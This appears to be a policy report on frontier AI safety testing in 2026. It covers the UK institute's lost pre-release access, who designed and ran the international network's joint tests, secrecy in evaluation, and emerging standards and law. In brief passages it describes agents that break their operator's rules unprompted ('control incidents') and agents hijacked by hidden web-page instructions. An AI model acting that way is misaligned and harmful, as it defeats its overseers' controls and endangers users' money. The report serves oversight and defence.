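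Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to a group of American organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, this was the first time UK AISI had not taken part in testing an Anthropic model before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the US. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

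On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By 25 September, Politico had reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

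That explanation is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American testers had finished with the model first. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 offers some support for American involvement. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story, cites Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

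On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Rozen, who covered the story for Reuters, got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople or the two companies. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech that UK AISI was testing the latest models. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had worked with the US and the developers for several weeks "to retain access". Some of the talks took place at the UN in New York and others at a meeting of AI developers that King Charles held in Scotland.

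The evidence for the different parts of this story varies in strength.

| Claim | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter and Anthropic's announcement | Nothing important |
| The White House asked both companies to let American testers go first | Politico's two anonymous sources, and a British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg | Public confirmation from the White House or either company |
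| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of this request | The timing and Anthropic's talk of coordination | A statement from Anthropic or the White House giving this reason |
| OpenAI withheld a model | None beyond the reported request | The name of a model that UK AISI did not receive |
| The US dropped the request | Reports by The Telegraph and Bloomberg | Public confirmation from the US |
| UK AISI is testing the latest models | Narayan's speech | A full list of the models |

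Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that either company had resumed sharing new models with the British. His word "retain" suggests that Britain had never lost access, and The Indian Express points out that ministers never confirmed a wider loss. NDTV Profit, which carried Bloomberg's story, still called the outcome a reversal of American policy.

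The White House probably made the request. A British official confirmed it, even though this was embarrassing for a government that wanted to lead on AI safety. The request may well explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but nobody has shown that it affected other models.

By early December, neither government appeared to have published the terms of the new arrangement or said whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree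 on principles that include independent verification. Burnham's requests, offers and proposals do not oblige companies to hand over their models.

Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when he was asked how long the new access would last. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments and list the loss of access as a national risk. A guarantee would have to be stronger than the memorandum Britain and the United States signed in April 2024, which evidently did not rule out such a request.

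Legal powers like the EU's might not have helped with Mythos 5.1 either. They cover models that companies offer in the EU, and Anthropic had limited this one to American organisations.

### Who designed and who ran the joint tests

The Network has mostly avoided this problem in its joint tests by choosing open-weight models, but some members still ran the tests while others worked on results they received. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, published in November 2026 by Sumaya Nur Adan and six colleagues, examines who did what in all three exercises.

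They distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, which tasks to use, how to score them and how to present the findings. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, money and access to models that a test needs. Suppose a Kenyan tester writes a task about fraud, and Singapore's institute runs it on its own platform and scores it under its own rules. The Kenyan tester has some say in the design but can't repeat the test or change how it is scored.

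The researchers made one record for each institute in each exercise. This gave 29 records for ten members and three exercises, because the US was absent from the third. Seven records list no role, because the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it. The table groups institutes with the same pattern of roles.

| Institutes | Pilot | Languages and cybersecurity | Agents |
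|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Advised | Absent |
| Japan | No recorded role | Led and ran models | Took part without running models |
| Australia | No recorded role | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, the Republic of Korea and the EU AI Office | No recorded role | Took part without running models | Ran models |
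| Canada and Kenya | No recorded role | Took part without running models | Took part without running models |

The institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs, so national wealth alone does not explain which institutes ran models. The EU AI Office's role was the opposite of Kenya's, since it ran agent cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

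Kenya's role grew, because its institute only marked and analysed responses in the second exercise, but for the third it also wrote tasks and tools. The institutes of Australia, France and Korea, which did not lead the third exercise either, also contributed to its design, but each of them ran models as well.

The record for Canada may be slightly too harsh. In the agent exercise, Canadian testers tried out Granite Guardian, a filter that is itself a language model, but they do not seem to have run the agents being tested.

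Being able to run the models matters most when a result looks wrong. One agent passed some fraud tasks far more often in Kiswahili than in English, and Kenyan testers with access to the agents could have repeated those tasks and tried to find out why. Kiswahili was also among the languages in which the LLM judges were least reliable. The people best able to notice the judges' mistakes had little control over the judges' instructions, though the researchers do not claim that this caused the mistakes.

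The study acknowledges that the published reports do not show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it, which is an important limit. Canada may have preferred to work on languages, and Kenya may also have agreed to specialise. The reports may also describe the leaders' work in more detail than everyone else's, so some roles may have gone unrecorded. Three researchers coded each case separately and settled their differences by discussion, but they do not report how often they disagreed. They plan to interview participants next.

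Some institutes could do much more on their own than others. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, writes that the British institute has over a hundred technical experts. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

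The same study covers twelve African evaluation projects, two of which are Kenya's parts in the joint tests. No project in which Africans controlled the design but not the infrastructure was more than partially independent. This is partly true by definition, because independence in the study includes being able to run and repeat a test.

Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its developers worked for the company. OpenAI could have ended the project's access to its models at any time. By contrast, South African researchers with no outside funding tested language models on university computers and cloud services they paid for. Computing power was not always the obstacle. Researchers in Barcelona used scans from five African countries to test software that reads ultrasound images, and needed only one ordinary graphics card.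 The African hospitals collected the images but had no recorded part in the analysis.

The researchers recommend that every member of a joint test lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. They also recommend giving members direct access to the models and computing power, and letting them publish separately and reuse the tools afterwards. This would make members less dependent on the leaders but could make results harder to compare, as happened with the first mathematics scores in the pilot.

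As a compromise that would take less work, the leader could run the full test and each member could rerun a sample in its own language. Australia and Japan did something similar in the second exercise. If Kenya's institute reran 30 tasks and got very different results from the leader's, the members would know where to look for a fault.

### What institutes can share and publish

Members also have to decide how much of a finished test to show one another and the public. Canada's institute wrote about this for the Seoul meeting, in *What information should AI evaluators share?* According to the AI Security Institute, the paper argues for "maximum transparency", meaning that evaluators should clearly state the purpose and method of a test so that others can trust the result and compare it with their own.

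The Canadians allow exceptions, which they call "selective disclosure". Evaluators would withhold sensitive details such as test data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and what they have learned about getting around safeguards. This is meant to prevent misuse and keep the tests out of training data.

An institute that keeps arithmetic problems secret only to prevent contamination can publish them once it stops using them. But it should not publish a question whose answer would help someone make a nerve agent, even after it stops using the test, because the answer would still be dangerous.

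Even when secrecy is justified, it makes faults in a test harder to find. Suppose an institute reports that a model correctly answered 42% of 300 secret questions about nerve agents. Outsiders can't check those questions for faults the way researchers checked the airline tasks of τ-Bench, so any faults could last for years.

The institute could let a second institute with suitable security repeat the test. The second institute would see the questions and might find mistakes in them, but it would repeat any mistake it overlooked. It could instead write 300 questions of its own from the same published definition. Agreement between the two scores would be stronger evidence that the result did not depend on one set of questions. If the scores disagreed, the institutes would probably have to compare the questions anyway.

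An institute can also prove that it did not change its secret questions after seeing the results. Before the test, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions. Changing even one word would give a different code. An inspector who later sees the file can recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. Matching codes show that the file is the same, but not that the questions are good.

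Governments need secure channels to share sensitive results, and the Network's members don't all have the same ones. In October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces their announcement, in which they agree to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Four of the Network's ten members belong to it, but Singapore, which helped lead all three joint tests, does not.

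Companies may also limit what evaluators can share. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* reports that none of the commercial programmes that gave the African projects credits or model access publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. The institutes have separate agreements, and it is unclear how far these let them share results on unreleased models with each other. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to soften its public criticism, even if its agreement contains no restriction.

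The Network did not name the models in its test of agents. The Canadian institute's two reasons for secrecy do not explain this, because naming the models would not have helped an attacker much or contaminated the tasks. The members may have wanted to keep a test of methods from becoming a ranking of models, or to avoid embarrassing developers whose cooperation they need.

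## How shared practice could become standards and rules

When institutes keep parts of a test secret, outsiders have to trust that the testers ran the test properly. Standards and laws can give outsiders more reason to trust them by setting out what a proper test involves and who may check it.

### From a laboratory's habit to a legal duty

In the Network's first joint test, the American and Singaporean teams got different mathematics scores partly because they set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A careful tester might record that limit out of habit. In July 2026 the Network's members advised all evaluators to record settings of this kind. A standards body could then make recording the limit a requirement in a standard, and a law could require developers to hire auditors who follow that standard.

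| Stage | Who decides | What can happen to those who ignore it | Example in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | One laboratory | Nothing | Reading some transcripts after a test |
| Guidance | An agency or a group of institutes | Readers may trust the result less | The Network's document of July 2026 |
| Formal standard | Experts in a standards body, by consensus | They may lose a certificate or a contract | Standards for managing AI, but apparently none for testing the most capable models |
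| Legal duty | A parliament or a regulator | A fine | The EU's rules on general-purpose models |

AI testing has not gone through these stages in order. Most of the work is still at the guidance stage, but EU law already requires good testing, even though no formal standard explains how to do it.

### The American drafts

CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, the American document on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and asked readers which of its practices were already best practices and which were only emerging. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

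The Network's ten members nonetheless based much of their own guidance on this unfinished American draft. NIST said in February that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft. This happened quickly and without a vote in any standards body, but if the final version differs, the members will have to decide whether to change their guidance too.

NIST has since published drafts on subjects that the Network's first document leaves out. NAAIMES, as the Network calls itself for short, did not cover how evaluators should build their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a news item from the American National Standards Institute, NIST AI 200-2 offers organisations a four-stage method for doing so. The Network also left out human uplift studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven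 Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on a draft about measuring uplift. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".)

NIST uses a separate process for texts that it wants to become formal standards. It began the process in March 2025 because people kept telling it two things that are hard to reconcile. They needed AI standards quickly, and they wanted many more kinds of experts to help write them. NIST therefore does much of the consultation before a standards body starts work:

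1. It proposes topics and asks which matter most.
2. It publishes a concept paper or outline for each topic it chooses.
3. It writes a draft and revises it after further comments.
4. It submits the result, called a "zero draft", to a standards body as a proposal.

The standards body can still change or reject the text. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, lists the NIST consortium among the sources of comments, along with emails, a working group on coordinating AI standards and listening sessions run by outside organisations. NIST first offered four topics and chose two, documentation and testing. It set aside risks from synthetic content and a common set of terms for the parts of AI systems.

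ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the documentation draft as the first the project has released. The table shows the stage each American document had reached.

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Comments closed on 31 March |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Designing tests for a particular organisation | Comments closed on 6 October |
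| NIST SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Comments open until 22 February 2027 |
| Zero draft on documentation | Public information about models and data sets | Comments closed on 16 September |
| Zero draft on testing | General concepts and requirements | Outline published, full draft apparently still to come |

NIST does not plan to focus on specific methods in the zero draft on testing. A tester could follow the eventual standard and still have to decide how to word a prompt, whether to use an LLM judge and how to score cheating.

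NIST announced six task groups for its consortium in May 2026, and two of them, on testing standards and documentation templates, work directly on these texts. The consortium seems to have added task groups since then, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a "Task Group 8", which deals with what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them.

### International standards and European law

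The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such organisations.

A company can earn this certificate without reaching any particular score. The auditor can check that the company has a procedure for testing whether its models help with fraud, and that staff follow it, but the management standard gives the auditor no way to determine whether the resulting score is accurate.

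European law deals more directly with evaluation scores. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how developers can meet that duty and asks for three qualities in an evaluation. A developer might report that its model completes 10% of a set of fraud tasks, while the EU AI Office measures 30%.

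- **Internal validity** means that the result is correct for the test itself. The developer's 10% would lack it if a low length limit had cut off many of the answers.
- **External validity** would be missing from both figures if real criminals used tools that neither tester gave the model.
- **Reproducibility** means that another team can get a consistent result with the same materials and conditions. If the developer did not record its settings, the AI Office could not even try.

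The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026. It can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is not a law, and a developer that does not sign it can show compliance in another way.

Developers can rely on the code until the EU has a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that follows the standard will then be presumed to meet the duties it covers. Whoever writes the standard will therefore decide much of what "external validity" means in a dispute over a fine.

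The demand for external validity will be hard to enforce for the worst risks because there are few or no real cases to compare with a test. The Commission will probably have to accept a reasoned argument that the test resembles a real attack, and experts could disagree in good faith about whether it is good enough.

Some U.S. states are working on rules about who checks AI developers. Illinois plans audits from 2028, and California plans a register of auditors. A register could help people find an auditor, but it would not specify how auditors should test a model.

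### What an auditor could use today

By December 2026, an auditor checking a developer's claims could follow the Network's guidance, run tests on Inspect and calculate uncertainty with published methods. NIST's new programme, which tests models on hidden data, could also help. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, owners of original data sets can submit them to learn how leading models perform, and developers can submit models to see how they compare with others. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme cannot yet check most claims about cyberattacks or the behaviour of agents.

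Auditors also have new official definitions of what can go wrong during training and testing. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. An event that comes close is a "near-miss". Auditors could use these definitions to count incidents the same way at different companies.

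The definition of a control incident leaves out one kind of failure that the Network tested. If an agent sends a user's money to a stranger because a web page contained a hidden instruction to do so, the agencies treat the action as instructed, even though the instruction came from an attacker. An auditor who counted only control incidents would miss the failures in the 38 tasks with hidden instructions in the Network's agent test. The distinction is reasonable because the two problems need different remedies, but an agent with few control incidents may still be easy to trick.

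Auditors need good records to count incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that NIST plans to study how developers should monitor their systems and keep logs. Without common rules, a company that keeps few logs might report fewer incidents than a more careful competitor.

There is plenty of advice on what an audit report should contain. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute for the Seoul meeting, says readers should be able to interpret a result, use it in deployment decisions, judge the test's limits and, where feasible, repeat the test. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on the circumstances of the test, asking auditors to report who they are, what they examined and how, what resources and access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

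*Audit Cards* found that most of the reports it examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. These details can change what a result means. If a model refused 98% of harmful requests, a reader should know whether the auditor wrote the requests or the developer supplied them.

The auditor would still have no official limit to compare most results with. The code of practice leaves developers to define the levels of risk they will accept, so an auditor can check whether a developer kept to its own limit but not whether the limit was sensible. The auditor would also have no settled methods for testing whole systems and no reference model with a certified score.

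Auditor independence is another gap. OpenAI, for example, chose its own four evaluators. An accountant who audits a company has accounting standards to work from, a professional licence and a legal right to see the books, but an AI auditor usually has none of these. The American incident practices also recommend independent external auditors, but companies don't have to follow the recommendation.

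### What experts agree on

A Delphi study is one way to find out which practices are ready for a standard. The organisers ask experts to rate a list of statements separately, show them how the others answered, and then ask them to rate the statements again. This lets experts change their minds without pressure from a senior colleague in a meeting. A 2026 Delphi study of AI evaluation surveyed four groups over two rounds, and they agreed on 27 items.

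The result of such a study depends heavily on the list the experts receive. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes how researchers prepared such a list for a later Delphi study. They extracted recommendations from published work, and two reviewers separately classified each one. The researchers then grouped the recommendations, mainly by purpose and evaluation stage, and revised the groups after experts commented.

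Agreement among experts shows what they would probably accept in a standard, but not that a practice makes results more accurate. For example, they might all agree that evaluators should read transcripts without knowing whether 20 are enough or 200 are needed. An experiment could answer that question better than another round of voting. The number of agreed items is also not very informative, because it is easier to agree on "report the uncertainty" than on how to calculate it.

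### Whether to set standards now

The case for waiting is that a standard could keep weak methods in use. If a standards body had required the school mathematics test GSM8K in 2023, developers might still have to run it, although it is now saturated. Standards bodies can revise their texts, but reaching consensus again takes time, and a new model can make a test obsolete in months.

Developers who know which tasks are in a fixed test can also train for them, which improves the score without making the model safer in general. A company that passes the required test may see little reason to pay for a better one, and an auditor who follows the standard has an excuse for missing a danger it does not cover.

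The argument against waiting is that developers already publish evaluation results and governments already use them. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes growing agreement across countries with different laws that today's evaluations are inadequate and need to be improved promptly. Finlay compares the present situation to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

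Without a standard, each developer can choose the test that suits it. Suppose a model is right at the limit for some danger, so that it has a 50% chance of passing any one of three equally respectable tests. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or about 88%.

A developer that runs all three tests and publishes the best result will usually seem to have a safe model. Real tests of the same danger are not fully independent, so the advantage would be smaller in practice, but the developer could gain it without falsifying anything. The same problem arises with scoring rules. A developer with METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol could have published only the one it preferred.

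A standard could already require testers to record settings, keep tuning questions separate from test questions, report uncertainty and disclose conflicts of interest, because these practices will still apply when stronger models appear. Test tasks go out of date quickly, so a standard should say how to choose and replace them instead of naming them permanently.

This division only partly solves the problem of choice. Under NIST AI 200-2, organisations build assessments around their own objectives, which suits a hospital that wants to test its note-taking software. But if two developers each designed their own test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks, a government could not compare the results. For the few dangers that concern every government, a public body would have to choose a common set of tasks, keep part of it secret and give it an expiry date. Developers should also have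 to declare each test before running it and publish the result, whatever it is. This would remove most of the advantage in the example above.

### Who could make the rules

A standards body cannot make a developer take the common tests it writes. Several recent proposals would give an international body more authority, and the British one is the broadest. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that the UK wanted to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on advanced AI, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He said this would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

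Principles will be much easier to agree on than standards. The Network's members agreed in 2024 that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, but two years later they were still discussing what a report should contain. The G20 works by consensus, so either the US or China could block a text that bound its companies.

Scientists made a narrower proposal in an open letter on 13 October. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Report, which cites Reuters. They argue that voluntary promises are not enough and that developers should at first keep their most advanced models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. They also want organisations that build or test models with advanced cyber skills to adopt strict containment standards immediately, while governments work on formal oversight.

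Containment is in some ways easier to standardise than testing. An inspector can check whether a computer is connected to the internet without settling how to measure a model's abilities. But deciding which models are skilled enough at hacking to need containment still requires a test with an agreed threshold.

Finlay's proposal to link the Network's institutes with the UN's scientific panel would add expertise and widen participation, but it would not add legal power. She compares the task with aviation, where governments created a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules. That comparison is an argument for a body with more authority than the panel has. Airlines also have a practical reason to follow common rules, because they need permission to land in other countries, whereas an AI developer can offer a model online to much of the world from a single country.

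The EU supports an international institution but is less eager for new rules. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems. The Act may give enough power to investigate and fine companies in the EU, but it cannot control what happens during a test in California of a model not yet offered to Europeans.

The strongest opposition comes from Washington. LBC reports that President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". His administration has preferred voluntary promises. In September six large AI and chip companies signed a White House accord. It covers internal evaluations, independent external audits and board oversight, but has no formal means of enforcement. According to TechRadar, a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, then had 120 days to recommend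 what the government should do next.

One possible result is an industry body that writes its own rules. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such bodies can have real power. The one that oversees American stockbrokers can fine and expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A similar body for AI could at least stop each developer from choosing its own test, but without a government supervisor, the developers could agree on an easy test.

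The United States resists binding rules on AI, but the administration wants the country to dominate international AI standards, and NIST is writing drafts for standards bodies to take up. If one of those bodies adopts an American text, the EU or another government could refer to it in a law. American companies operating abroad would then have to follow a practice that is voluntary in the United States.
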